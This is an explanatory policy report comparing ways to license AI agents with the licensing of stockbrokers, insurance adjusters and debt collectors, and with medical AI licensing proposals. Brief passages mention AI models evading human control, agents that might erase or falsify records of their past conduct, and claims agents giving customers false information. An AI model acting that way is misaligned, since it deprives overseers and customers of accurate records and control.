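# Licensing individual AI agents instead of the companies that build them

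## What it means to license an agent

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions for someone, such as calling customers, settling insurance claims or renewing prescriptions. Licensing an agent means that a public authority permits a specific agent, set up in a specific way, to do a specific job, and that anyone who uses an unlicensed agent for that job breaks the law. The idea comes from the licenses that states already require people to hold in trades such as stockbroking, insurance adjusting and debt collection. Some laws and bills would now treat certain agents similarly. Licensing an agent differs from licensing the company that trained its underlying AI model, which was the main licensing proposal of 2023 and 2024.

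### Agents and their configurations

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes an old description of this arrangement as an "ancient device for getting business done." Computer scientists use "agent" for programs that run without constant direction, respond to their surroundings and pursue a goal over time.

Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent products using a working definition. Each product had to operate with little human oversight and pursue a broad goal by making at least three tool calls on its own (requests to other programs, such as a search engine or a payment system). It also had to be able to change something outside the conversation and handle loosely worded instructions across related tasks. The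 index excluded products built for a single field, such as legal analysis. A state would probably want to license those products, so the tests of independence and outside effect are more useful for a licensing law than the test of versatility.

Bovell's *Should AI Agents Require a License?* uses flight booking as an example. Suppose a travel company sets up an agent that books flights for its customers. The agent runs on a language model, a large file of numbers (the weights) that another company produced by training. The travel company writes instructions, such as to ask before booking any trip with two stops. It connects the agent to a flight search, the airlines' booking systems and a payment service, which are its tools. It adds a memory that holds each customer's seat preference, and data sources such as its own refund policy. It sets permissions, so that the agent may spend up to $800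 without asking and may never cancel a ticket. It also adds safeguards, such as a separate program that blocks a booking if the destination differs from the one the customer typed. Together, these make up the agent's configuration, meaning everything that determines how the agent behaves.

Without the spending limit and the destination check, the same model can misread a request and put a customer who wanted Toronto on an expensive flight to Abu Dhabi. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that act through their users' accounts, similarly argues that permission to organize travel options should not automatically cover purchases or cancellations.

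The developer is the company that trained the model, and the operator is the company that set up the agent and put it to work. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT Agent, which runs on its own model. Often a third company sells the operator a platform for building agents. HubSpot, a business software company, sells one called Breeze, which runs only on OpenAI's models and lets customers build an agent by filling in a template. By default a Breeze agent needs approval for its actions, but a customer can set one to start automatically when a record changes and run without approval. Two businesses can therefore use the same model and platform but end up with agents that differ greatly in how independently they act. Staufer and colleagues call the result a "joint product", in which the platform company cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect the model.

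Nearly all of the 30 products in the index depended on three model families, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, but the number of agents is far larger. In July 2026 Microsoft said that companies had registered 40 million agents with Agent 365, its system for keeping track of them, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (2026). Microsoft spoke of "tens of thousands of companies," which means an average of several hundred agents or more per company. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* records a count above 50 million a quarter later. These totals do not show how many of the agents do useful work, a question that Office 365 for IT Pros also raised, and only a small share can be doing anything that a state would license. Even so, an authority that examined agents one by one would face far more applicants than one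 that examined developers.

Agents are hard to count. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes how DBS Bank prepares credit memos with chains of 70 to 80 specialized agents, while people remain responsible for the final analysis. A license for "the agent" that does this job would have to cover the whole chain or name the agents in it that matter.

### License, certification and registration

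People use these three words loosely, including in state laws. The easiest way to tell them apart is by what happens to someone who goes without each one.

| Form | What the applicant must show | Someone who works without it |
|---|---|---|
| License | Qualifications, usually training or an examination | Breaks the law |
| Certification | That a standard set by a public or private body is met | Works lawfully, but may not use the certified title |
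| Registration | Name, address and services offered, with little or no proof of quality | Breaks the law, but could have complied by filing a form |

Under the Vermont Statutes' *Review of Regulatory Laws*, which closely follows this scheme, practicing without a license is unlawful, but a person without certification breaks the law only by claiming the title. A credential called a certificate can still be a license. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) gives the example of the "certified nurse aide," who in many states may not do the job in a nursing facility without the certificate. Likewise, an AI bill creates a license if it bars agents without a "certificate" from doing the work.

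Several research proposals would certify agents rather than license them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that an agent's developer give an outside body a working copy of the agent and a written argument about how independently it operates. The body would then run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists things such certificates could attest to, including which tools an agent can reach and how it handles sensitive information. A legislature could turn either scheme into licensing by barring agents without the certificate from a line of work.

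Registration requires much less than licensing. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes legal scholar Kevin Werbach's proposal for tiers of registration modeled on corporate law, with a unique identifier for each agent at the lowest tier. The paper also points out that a register alone controls little. The European Union's register of AI systems records that a system exists and who provides it, but it does not link the system's conduct to its entry, and it omits agents whose uses fall outside the EU's list of high-risk purposes.

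Licensing statutes are also written for human applicants. Vermont defines a license as an "individual, nontransferable authorization." The West Virginia Code reserves an occupational license for an individual who meets "personal qualifications" and treats business licenses separately. A legislature that wanted to license an agent would have to say what replaces a person's schooling and examination, and what "nontransferable" means for something that anyone with the files can copy.

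The National Governors Association quotes four conditions from Nebraska for when licensing is appropriate: the work could do the public enough harm to justify restricting entry, practitioners are highly independent and hard to supervise, lawmakers can define the scope of practice clearly, and the work does not consist mainly of things that anyone may do. For an agent, the scope of practice would be the tasks, customers and degree of independence that the license allows. The flight-booking agent fails the last condition, since anyone may book a trip for a friend. Bovell would instead require a license for any fully autonomous agent that spends money or signs contracts, whatever the trade. That would extend licensing beyond the occupations that already restrict entry, where Nebraska's approach would keep it, and into a great deal of ordinary commerce.

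The condition about supervision is harder to apply because, in practice, the records of what agents do are patchy. Software can record every step it takes, which should make an agent easier to watch than an adjuster out on the road. But Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 products they studied offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit.

### Four possible license holders

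A state could put the license in any of four places.

An authority could license the developer. It would then examine how the company trains, tests and secures its models, but not the spending limit that a travel company sets for an agent built on one of them. Withdrawing the license would affect every agent built on those models, including the good ones.

The state could license the operator, much as it licenses a business. Bovell leans toward this approach for companies. A firm with 100,000 agents would not need a license for each, but agents that handle high-value transactions or negotiate outside the firm would have to be tied to one corporate license. The license holder would have an address and a bank account, but the state would have to rely on the operator to set up each agent properly.

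A responsible human could hold the license instead. One version would license the engineers who build AI, but the precedent is discouraging. Hadley (2022), in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, recounts that Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, although the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, opposed the step as "premature." A national exam followed in 2013, but its organizers dropped it in April 2019, after 81 candidates had taken it in five sittings. The low turnout shows that engineers saw little reason to take an exam that most could work without passing, but it doesn't show that licensing engineers cannot work.

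*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey by economists, considers another version, in which every agent that enters into a contract must be registered to an identified human or company accountable for all its actions. But few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent, and users are giving agents increasingly broad instructions, such as the survey's example, "go make $1 million."

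The remaining option is to license the agent itself. Some person or company still has to apply, pay the fee and answer in court, unless the law also gives agents legal personhood and assets of their own, which the same survey discusses as a separate route. But the authority examines the agent instead of the applicant. It tests a specific configuration for a specific job, and permission for one agent does not cover the operator's other agents. A state can also combine the options, for instance by requiring a licensed operator for every licensed agent.

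### The earlier debate about licensing developers

In 2023 and 2024, "licensing AI" nearly always meant the first of these options. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses models capable enough to endanger public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. It considers requiring developers to get a government license before deploying such a model widely, and possibly before training one. Developers would keep the license by showing that they met safety standards. The paper treats licensing as justified only for the riskiest activities, and warns that requiring it for the models that existed then could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

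*Certified Safe* (2024) names Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, among the supporters of making developers seek approval, and cites a framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published in September 2023. Its own plan borrows from the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the developer and the regulator would draw up a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a card stating the conditions under which it could lawfully be deployed. The plan would already have approved individual models rather than companies. Congress passed no such law in 2023 or 2024.

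Agents in regulated trades raised a different worry. An agent that handles insurance claims might refuse valid claims, or give customers false information about their policies, thousands of times a week, though it is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. A model can do this even if it is far below any computing threshold or has passed every test for dangerous knowledge. States also already had rules about who may do such work. *An Economy of AI Agents* suggests that markets may need "a digital analog of occupational licensing," with special training required of agents in fields such as law and finance, and leaves open whether public or private bodies should run it.

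### The case for licensing the agent, and the doubt

The case for licensing agents rests on the claim that harm depends on an agent's job and setup as well as its model. Anderljung and colleagues, who advocated licensing developers, accepted part of this, writing that "risk is often contextual" and that understanding a model's capabilities is not enough. Staufer and colleagues go further, arguing that the behavior that matters for safety comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as its model, so regulators who read only the model's documentation may be falsely reassured. At the end of 2025, four of the 30 products they studied had a published safety document about the agent itself, and 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests. They also report that so many agents run on so few models that evaluators can study those models closely, which favors looking at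 developers. Evaluators could then find a fault in a model before it reached every operator, but they would have to test the finished agent to find a missing spending limit.

An agent's software can change after it is licensed, so the agent in use may no longer be the one that passed. In a survey reported by Marshall (2026) in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, 47% of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees said their company had replaced the model inside a working system in the past year while keeping the application around it. Of those who had made a swap, 70% said it took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and only 13% found it close to a change of settings. Editing an instruction or raising a spending limit is much quicker. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* would have the builder repeat the whole certification procedure whenever the agent's technical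 specifications or surroundings change. At the rate in Marshall's survey, model swaps alone would send many agents back for certification every year or two.

Software also has no career to lose. A stockbroker who loses a license loses a livelihood and the value of years of training, and that threat gives other brokers a reason to behave. Revoking an agent's license costs the operator some business, but the operator may be able to rename a copy, adjust a few instructions and apply again. *An Economy of AI Agents* adds that, without reliable record-keeping, agents might erase or falsify evidence of their past conduct. How serious this problem is for agent licenses depends on how much the licenses of brokers, adjusters and collectors work through fear of losing them rather than through examinations, supervision and the duties of the firms that employ them.

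## How brokers, adjusters and debt collectors are licensed

Stockbrokers, insurance adjusters and debt collectors may all need official permission to work, but fear of losing it is only part of why they follow the rules. Brokers pass exams, and their firms must legally supervise them. Adjusters usually hold personal licenses, though those employed by insurers often don't need one. Debt collectors mostly work under their agency's license. Regulators of brokers and adjusters have also dealt with software that does part of the job for more than ten years.

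### Brokers and their firms

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization overseen by the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), handles most of the licensing of US stockbrokers. A brokerage firm has to become a member of FINRA, and the people who carry out its securities business have to register individually. This individual registration works as a license because it requires exams.

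FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories* divides registered staff at brokerage firms into representatives, who do the firm's securities business, and principals, who manage it and supervise others. A new general representative has to pass two exams, one on the basics of the industry and one for the role. A principal normally qualifies as a representative first and then takes a further exam. Someone who sells only mutual funds, variable annuities and similar products can take an exam for a narrower registration, but needs the broader one to sell ordinary shares. Operations staff may work for 120 days while they try to pass their exam, and trainees in investment banking may work for up to six months without registering if the firm records who they are and when they began.

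A broker's registration is valid only at a particular firm. When a broker joins, the firm submits fingerprints and files Form U4, which covers the broker's past jobs, criminal record and customer complaints. When the broker leaves, the firm has 30 days to file Form U5, which gives the reason. FINRA publishes much of this information in BrokerCheck, a free online database, so customers and new employers can see complaints and disciplinary actions from earlier jobs. An AI agent would have no such record unless a state created one.

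FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system that suits its business and to assign every registered person to a principal with authority over that person's type of work. If a broker cheats a customer, FINRA can therefore discipline the broker, any principal who failed to supervise the broker, and the firm. It can fine people, suspend them or bar them from the industry, and it can expel firms. FINRA also requires registered people to complete continuing education by December 31 each year for every registration they hold.

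### The people who design trading algorithms

In 2015 FINRA observed that firms were using software to do trading that would have required a person to register. It was concerned that some of the software's designers did not know the securities rules well enough, so it proposed requiring the designers to register. The only comment letter, from an association of firms' registration staff, supported the proposal, and the SEC (2016) approved it on April 7.

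The rule covers any "algorithmic trading strategy," meaning an automated system that generates or routes orders for shares or convertible debt. FINRA's filing with the SEC gave examples such as programs that profit from price differences involving index funds, and programs that hedge a position or limit its losses. The definition excludes programs that only pass complete orders to a market and programs that recommend a portfolio but cannot place the orders.

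Whoever is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying such a program has to register as a securities trader, and so does whoever supervises that work from day to day. If a head trader devises a strategy and a lead developer builds it with a team of junior programmers, the head trader and lead developer have to register but the junior programmers do not. The lead developer takes the same exam as any other securities trader, which tests knowledge of the securities rules. FINRA expected that designers who knew the rules would make fewer programs that send erroneous orders, flood markets with messages or trade with themselves.

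A "significant modification" generally means a change to the code that affects the strategy's logic and functioning. Replacing a strategy's benchmark index counts, but switching data suppliers generally doesn't. This test would be awkward to apply to AI agents, because an operator can change what an agent does by editing its written instructions without changing the code.

FINRA's rules also cover firms that buy their algorithms. If an outside company did all the design work, nobody at the firm has to register as the designer, but an employee who directs an outside company in building a custom program does have to register. Even if the firm buys a program off the shelf and never modifies it, the person who monitors its performance has to be a registered trader. The firm is responsible for the program's trading in every case. An operator that builds an agent on another company's model is in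 much the same position, and a state could require it to name a qualified person who monitors the agent.

The 2016 rule gives FINRA someone to question about each algorithm, but it does not require anyone to test the algorithm or approve it before use. A designer can know the securities rules well and still write a faulty program. In its order, the SEC gave no evidence that registering designers reduces errors. It said only that better education "may reduce" the misconduct FINRA had identified.

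As worded, FINRA's rule would apply to an AI agent that places orders for shares. It wouldn't apply to an agent that gives customers investment advice and leaves the orders to them, although a broker who gave the same advice would have to register. Another part of the rule may cover some of these agents, because it requires managers who approve the business requirements for "sales and trading systems" to register as operations professionals. This presumably includes a manager who decides what a sales chatbot should do.

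FINRA has not created a registration for AI agents themselves. Its *GenAI*, published in December 2025, describes FINRA's rules as technologically neutral, so firms that use AI have the same duty to supervise as before. A month later, FINRA executive Ruppert reported in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that member firms were beginning to explore agents that converse with people and others that execute trades. Ruppert added that the post created no new requirements. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* also noted that there were no formal rule changes yet. No title in FINRA's *Notices* for 2026, through the end of November, is about registering AI agents.

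FINRA issued its newest guidance on December 7, 2026. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reported that a quarter of FINRA's member firms had told it they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA suggested that firms keep agents out of systems for trading, payments and changes to accounts, log what the agents do, and make clear who may shut them down. A firm that followed these suggestions would have no agent that could place a customer's order, so for now FINRA is steering firms away from the agents for which a broker-style license would make most sense.

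### Adjusters and the people exempt from licensing

An adjuster investigates an insurance claim and works out what the insurer owes. Washington law distinguishes independent adjusters, who represent insurers, from public adjusters, who represent policyholders (Washington State Legislature, 2021). Its definition of an adjuster excludes insurers' salaried employees and lawyers who occasionally adjust losses. Insurers often use their own employees for this work, according to the *State Licensing Handbook* of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organization of state insurance regulators. An employee and an outside contractor in Washington can therefore settle identical claims for the same insurer, but only the contractor needs a license.

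The usual reason for such an exemption is that the state already regulates the insurer. The same reasoning could exempt an insurer's own AI claims agent while an identical agent at an outside claims company needed a license. A legislature that copied the adjuster's license for AI would have to decide whether to keep the exemption, because a large insurer's in-house agent might settle more claims than all the licensed agents combined.

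The NAIC (2008) guideline for states would also not require a license for people who only gather facts about a claim, give technical help to a licensed adjuster, or investigate suspected fraud without deciding payment. An AI agent that reads damage photographs for a human adjuster would be doing this kind of work. The guideline draws the line at deciding the claim, which is a sensible place to draw it for software as well.

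Licensing requirements vary by state. Justia's *Compilation of Rules and Regulations of the State of Georgia* requires at least 20 hours of instruction for each major line of insurance, followed by an exam within 12 months. Holders of certain professional designations can skip the exam. Nebraska licenses public adjusters, but the 11 license types that its insurance department listed for the Nebraska Legislature's *Occupational Regulation Review of the Nebraska Department of Insurance* (2024) don't include one for independent adjusters. The draft revision in NAIC's *Independent Adjuster Licensing Guideline* (2026) includes an optional apprentice license, the closest thing in this trade to a supervised period.

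Insurance regulators also check applicants' criminal and licensing histories. Federal law bars people convicted of certain crimes of dishonesty from working in insurance unless a regulator consents in writing. States disagree about what counts as a conviction, for example when a court has sealed the record. They share licensing records through the NAIC, so one state can learn that another has revoked someone's license.

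Nebraska rarely revokes insurance licenses. From 2019 to 2024, its insurance department issued 163,523 licenses of all types, denied 87 applications and revoked 89 licenses, or about one revocation for every 1,800 licenses issued. The department took the few denials as a sign that entry is easy, and the few revocations as a sign that most people in the business are honest. The low number of revocations could also mean that the threat of losing a license deterred misconduct, or that the department caught few offenders.

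### The software that settles phone claims

Insurance for phones and other portable devices generates many small, similar claims. Beginning around 2011, several states exempted call-center staff who take these claims from adjuster licensing if a computer system makes the decision. The legal term for such a system is an "automated claims adjudication system."

Florida's version, which dates from 2012, appears in full in Florida Senate's *Portable electronics insurance claims; exemption; licensure restriction* (2014), and a copy that FindLaw carried in June 2026 has the same wording. It defines the system as a "preprogrammed" one that takes in the details of a portable-electronics claim, works out the payment and settles the claim. The law then sets three conditions:

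- Only a licensed independent adjuster, a licensed insurance agent (a human salesperson) or a supervised employee may use the system.
- The system must comply with the insurance code's requirements for paying claims.
- A licensed independent adjuster who is an officer of a licensed business must certify that the system complies with the law.

A customer with a cracked phone might call and describe what happened. An employee without a license enters the answers, and the system calculates the payment and closes the claim. The employee must work for a licensed business or its affiliate, and one licensed adjuster or agent may supervise no more than 25 such employees. The supervisor does not have to approve each claim. Because the limit applies to employees, the law does not limit how many claims the system may decide.

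Of the rules for these three trades, this Florida provision comes closest to a license for software. The system has a defined job, and someone must certify it before unlicensed staff may rely on it. But that person works in the industry, not for the state, and may be an officer of the company that runs the system. The provision doesn't require the officer to run a particular test, send the certificate to the insurance department or recertify the system after an update. The state can probably discipline a careless officer mainly through the officer's own adjuster license.

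Other states adopted close variants:

| State | What its provision adds or leaves out |
|---|---|
| Minnesota | A 2011 law with nearly the same definition |
| Utah | Also requires someone to certify the system |
| Alabama | Exempts people who enter claims into the system and pass on the results |
| North Carolina | The unlicensed employee may not exercise any discretion over the claim |
| Oregon | The system must comply with the insurance code, but the definition has no certification clause |

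The texts come from the Minnesota Legislature, FindLaw (2025) for Utah, Counsel Stack for Alabama, the North Carolina General Assembly, and Public.Law's *Exemptions from adjuster licensing requirement* for Oregon. North Carolina's condition shows the reasoning. Adjusters need a license because adjusting takes judgment, so an employee who exercises none doesn't need a license, and the judgment now rests with whoever programmed the system.

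An AI agent would fit poorly into these laws. "Preprogrammed" doesn't describe a language model well, since nobody writes out in advance how it will treat each claim. Florida's law also covers only portable electronics and allows only licensed people and supervised employees to use the system, so an agent that took the customer's call itself would fall outside the exemption. A state could fairly easily amend its law, for instance to cover windshield claims and let customers use the system directly. But it would then be relying much more on an officer's signature, because an agent's behavior is harder to check by reading its code than the behavior of a fixed set of rules.

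For other types of claims, regulators have so far relied on human review. The Texas Department of Insurance reminded companies in *Use of artificial intelligence* (2026) that only a licensed person may investigate or adjust losses, or supervise the handling of claims. It also expects a person to review and agree with every consequential decision that a company makes with AI before the company acts on it. A fully independent AI claims agent could not meet that expectation, however well it performed in tests.

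### Debt collectors and their agencies

States that license debt collection generally license the collection agency and let it choose its staff. Minnesota also licenses agencies, but it registers each individual collector as well, under rules set out in the Minnesota Legislature's *Licensing and Registration* (2025).

A debt collection agency in Minnesota pays $500 for its license and $400 for each annual renewal. The state's commerce commissioner may investigate its reputation, integrity, competence and net worth, and may charge it up to $500 for the initial investigation. The agency must also post a bond, a guarantee from which the state or customers can recover money if it breaks the rules. The bond starts at $50,000 and rises with the amount collected from Minnesota debtors, to a maximum of $100,000, according to Labyrinth, a company that helps businesses obtain licenses. Companies that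 buy debts also need an agency license, according to the Minnesota Department of Commerce's *Debt Collections*.

Registering a collector costs $10 a year and involves no exam. The agency must first search national criminal records, attorney licensing records and the records of every county where the person has lived in the past five years. It then files the form and confirms that the person meets the requirements. The commissioner may review the agency's screening process. The collector may start work as soon as the agency submits the application, and may continue unless the commissioner finds the person ineligible. Acting as a collector without registering is a misdemeanor, and so is running an agency without a license.

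Minnesota thus knows who the collectors are, but it relies on the collection agencies that employ them to keep out unsuitable people, so the agencies are in effect the examiners. A broker's firm also files the forms and supervises the work, but the broker has to pass exams that the firm does not control.

These rules were not written with software in mind. O*NET OnLine's *License* reproduces a Minnesota definition of a collector as a "person" who acts under an agency's authority, and the law requires agencies to register the "individuals" they employ. An agency that replaced 50 callers with an AI agent would apparently have 50 fewer people to register and would not have to register the AI agent. The agency would still need its license and bond. If the AI agent harassed debtors, the state could act against the agency but would have no record of which AI agent made the calls or how the agency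 had set it up.

An older clause in the same definition comes closer to covering software. A business counts as a collection agency if it supplies creditors with form letters and with "collection systems" under a name that sounds like a collection agency's, even if debtors pay the creditor directly. The clause seems aimed at creditors that pretend to have hired an agency. A company that sold creditors an AI caller with an agency-like name might also need a license, if its scripts counted as form letters.

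### Whether a chatbot can solicit or negotiate insurance

Every state also requires a license to "sell, solicit, or negotiate" insurance. In Husch Blackwell's *Insurance Conversations with a Robot*, lawyers tried to find out whether a popular chatbot already does any of these things.

The lawyers first told the chatbot about a driver in Austin, Texas, who had a 2021 BMW and drove a short distance each day, and asked what insurance to get. It gave average prices, named some insurers and suggested a comparison tool. The lawyers compared this to the advice business magazines publish. They then asked the chatbot to act as the driver's personal insurance agent and recommend a policy. It named an insurer and a policy with specific coverage, estimated a premium of $75 to $110 a month, and offered to help with the insurer's quote form. The lawyers thought this closely resembled an exchange with a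 licensed agent. As far as they knew, the company behind the chatbot had no insurance license.

Whether the second answer broke the law depends on Arizona's legal definitions, which the lawyers quote. Arizona defines "solicit" as trying to sell insurance, or urging someone to apply for a particular kind of insurance from a particular company. The chatbot recommended one insurer's auto policy and listed getting a quote from that insurer as the next step, so a regulator could reasonably call this soliciting. The company behind the chatbot could reply that it was answering a question and had no stake in the sale.

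The case that a general-purpose chatbot is "negotiating" insurance is weaker. Advising a buyer about the benefits of a particular policy counts as negotiating only if the adviser also sells insurance or obtains it for buyers, and a general-purpose chatbot usually does neither. The same advice from an insurance agency's own chatbot could count, because the agency sells insurance.

Husch Blackwell left the question open, and I know of no reason in the definitions to expect one answer for all chatbots.

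The same product gave generic advice in one conversation and acted as an insurance agent in the next, so a regulator would have to look at what the system tells customers as well as how its operator describes it.

If a chatbot solicits insurance, the company behind it needs the license. State laws define a "person" as an individual or a business entity, and software is neither. The model law on which most states base their rules also requires a licensed business to name a licensed individual who is responsible for its compliance. A licensed agency that runs a sales chatbot therefore already has a responsible human. The laws do not settle whether that is enough when no licensed human takes part in the conversation.

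Regulators have not closed this gap. The Texas bulletin lists soliciting or receiving an application and collecting a premium among the acts that require a license, but it doesn't explain how the requirement applies to a chatbot. The Mississippi Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2026) addresses insurers authorized to do business in the state, which leaves out a technology company that has never sought that authority. The March edition of NAIC's *Producer Licensing (D) Task Force Meeting Summary Report* (2026) lists the priorities of its task force on licensing insurance sellers. They include the security of remote exams and the meaning of "conviction," but not AI, and the August summary has no item on AI doing licensed work.

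### Three different things to license

The table compares the three regimes, with Minnesota as the example for debt collection.

| | Brokers | Independent adjusters | Debt collectors in Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission | The firm and each individual | Usually the individual; an insurer's employees are often exempt | The agency needs a license; each collector needs a registration |
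| Entry test | Exams for each role | Usually an exam, sometimes a course | None for collectors |
| Background check | Fingerprints and disclosures, filed by the firm | Criminal history, with a federal bar for some crimes | Criminal-record search by the agency |
| Bond | Held by the firm | Varies by state | $50,000 to $100,000, held by the agency |
| Supervision | A named principal for each person | Varies; up to 25 unlicensed staff per supervisor for phone claims in Florida | Left largely to the agency |
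| Public record | BrokerCheck, with complaints and discipline | State license records | License on display at the agency's office |
| Discipline | Fines, suspensions and bars for people; expulsion for firms | Suspension or revocation by the state | Action against the agency; criminal penalty for unlicensed work |
| Software that does the work | Designers of trading algorithms register | An officer certifies systems for phone claims in some states | No specific rule for AI callers |

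Licensing AI agents like brokers would therefore be quite different from licensing them like debt collectors. Under the broker model, each agent would have its own exam, a named human supervisor and a public history that followed it from one operator to the next. This system would be expensive to run, and someone would have to write an exam suited to software. The collector model would rely mainly on the operator's license and bond, and the agents would only have to be listed. Under Minnesota's current fees, an operator would pay $5,000 a year to list 500 agents, and it could start using them the day it filed the forms.

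## Proposals to license AI systems, compared

The proposals closest to professional licensing come from medicine rather than brokerage, insurance or debt collection. One would put AI models through exams and a residency, like new doctors. Another would create a new kind of licensed health care company. Outside medicine, a US Senate bill, a New York bill and several academic papers would register, license or certify AI across many trades at once. Most of these proposals would give the license or registration to a company, and they differ mainly in how closely anyone would examine the software.

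### Exams and a residency for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates AI for diagnosis and treatment as a medical device. It has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks such as classifying lung lesions. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra argue that this approach works poorly when a single model can do many different tasks. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, a summary from the University of Pennsylvania research institute Penn LDI, adds that one company may build the model, another may fine-tune it (train it further for a particular use) and others may supply plug-ins, leaving nobody clearly accountable for the finished product.

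One proposal compares today's worries about AI, such as made-up answers and performance that declines over time, with worries in the late 1800s about quack remedies and poorly trained doctors. Medical licensing sets standards for entry and requires continued checks on doctors after they qualify, and the proposal argues that AI needs both.

Suppose a company wants a license for an AI system that adjusts blood pressure medication. The system would first take the equivalent of a national board exam, which would test each skill the job requires. It would then do a "residency," a supervised pilot at a health system accredited to run one. If it passed, its license would list what it may do, for which patients and how independently. Each hospital could restrict it further, and could switch it off if its results fell short of local standards.

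Every year the system would take updated tests, and the board would review how it had performed with patients. Digital licensing boards would also handle complaints, and could put a system on probation, order a patch or extra safeguards, or suspend or revoke its license. They would keep a public database of disciplined models and the plans for correcting them, much like the records BrokerCheck keeps on brokers.

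Under the proposal, a new federal board would ideally run the licensing system. The proposal also includes a version that relies on existing bodies, in which the FDA would assess systems before they reached patients, so that developers would not have to apply in 50 states, and state medical boards would handle discipline.

Trang (2025) reported in *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?* that the license would go to the developer for its base model. This does not fit well with the complaint about products that several companies build together. The license would not cover a hospital's own instructions, data connections and permissions. The hospital's AI committee would have to examine those, and a small rural hospital may have nobody able to do so.

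Liability would depend on how independently the system works. For a restricted license or a high-risk function, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable. For lower-risk functions that the system performs more independently, the developer would be. This makes whoever is best placed to prevent a mistake liable for it. But it gives developers a reason to keep a doctor nominally in charge, because a doctor who approved hundreds of recommendations a day without reading them closely would still take the blame. The proposal also leaves open which developer would pay when one company trained the model and another fine-tuned it.

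The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), a bill in Congress, would go further by permitting AI systems to prescribe medication without a human signing off. In November 2025, Bressman and colleagues described it as under consideration and thought that independent practice "may still be a stretch." If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

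### A license for companies that provide AI care

The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (version 2.0, published August 17, 2026) is a model bill from a think tank that promotes policies to state governments. It argues that doctors are in short supply, rural hospitals are closing and patients wait too long for specialists, so delaying useful AI also harms people. Patients already use consumer health apps that no state licenses and that may carry no insurance. Banning AI care may push people toward those apps, whereas licensing it would give them an insured provider they could sue. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants also began with supervised practice. The argument is strongest for patients who would otherwise see nobody, and weaker where AI would replace an available doctor.

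The bill would license companies that provide AI services, not the software itself. It defines the license holder, an "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider," as a "corporate or legal entity." The company must name an official to receive legal notices and certify its filings. If its AI acts on patients' cases, with or without supervision, the company must also name a licensed physician as medical director. Each service must stay within the specifications and intended use that the company filed with the state. In effect, this ties the license's scope to what the company has shown its AI can do.

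Whether a company needs a license depends on how independently the AI works and how serious the patient's condition is. The bill marks the degree of independence with a "modifier" from L0 to L3:

| Patient's condition | AI gives information | AI suggests options | AI acts under supervision | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | No license | No license | No license, unless it orders drugs, tests or devices (L2) | L3 |
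| Chronic or non-critical | No license | No license | L2 | L3 |
| Critical or time-sensitive | No license | L1 | L2 | L3 |

An L0 license is for companies that don't need a license but want one, for example to bill for their services. A company with an L2 or L3 license could order prescription drugs, but not controlled substances.

Each license also has a class. Class A covers AI care that the state regulates as a professional service, without relying on FDA clearance. Class B covers FDA-cleared products, and clearance automatically makes a company eligible. Class C covers coaching, monitoring and therapy that do not involve a diagnosis. A company whose AI adjusted blood pressure medication on its own, without FDA clearance, would apply for Class A with an L3 modifier.

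Class A has a legal weakness. It treats AI care as the practice of medicine, which states regulate, instead of as a device, which the FDA regulates. A state cannot decide for the FDA whether AI care counts as a device. Under the bill, the license does not authorize anything that federal law expressly prohibits, so a Class A company might hold a state license and still need the FDA's permission.

#### The provisional license and its exceptions

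New companies would normally start with a two-year provisional license in a regulatory sandbox, a program that lets companies try out a service under close watch. To get a full license, a company would have to show that its AI did at least as well as a reasonably prudent human in the same specialty. During the provisional period, the state could limit where the AI operates, how many patients it treats and which conditions it handles. The state could also require doctors to review a set number of cases before the AI worked without them, much like a human trainee's supervised period.

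The exceptions are broad. The state could end the two years early for a company that had clearly met the benchmarks. A company with an unrestricted license from another state could usually skip the provisional period, unless that state's rules gave patients materially weaker protection. The limits on location and patient numbers would not apply to a consenting patient if a doctor attested to one of several needs, such as multiple chronic conditions or living in an area with a shortage of health professionals. Many people would qualify, including some of the patients whom an unproven system could hurt most. The state could still require doctors to review these patients' cases.

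#### Deadlines that favor the applicant

The state would have 30 days to tell a company that its application was incomplete, and then 90 days to decide. If the state missed the first deadline, the application would count as complete. If it missed the second, the company would automatically get a provisional license once one of its officials swore that it met the requirements for insurance, bonding, safety, reporting and compliance. This license would last until the state decided, or for 90 days at most. An ethics review could extend the deadline for a decision by 30 days.

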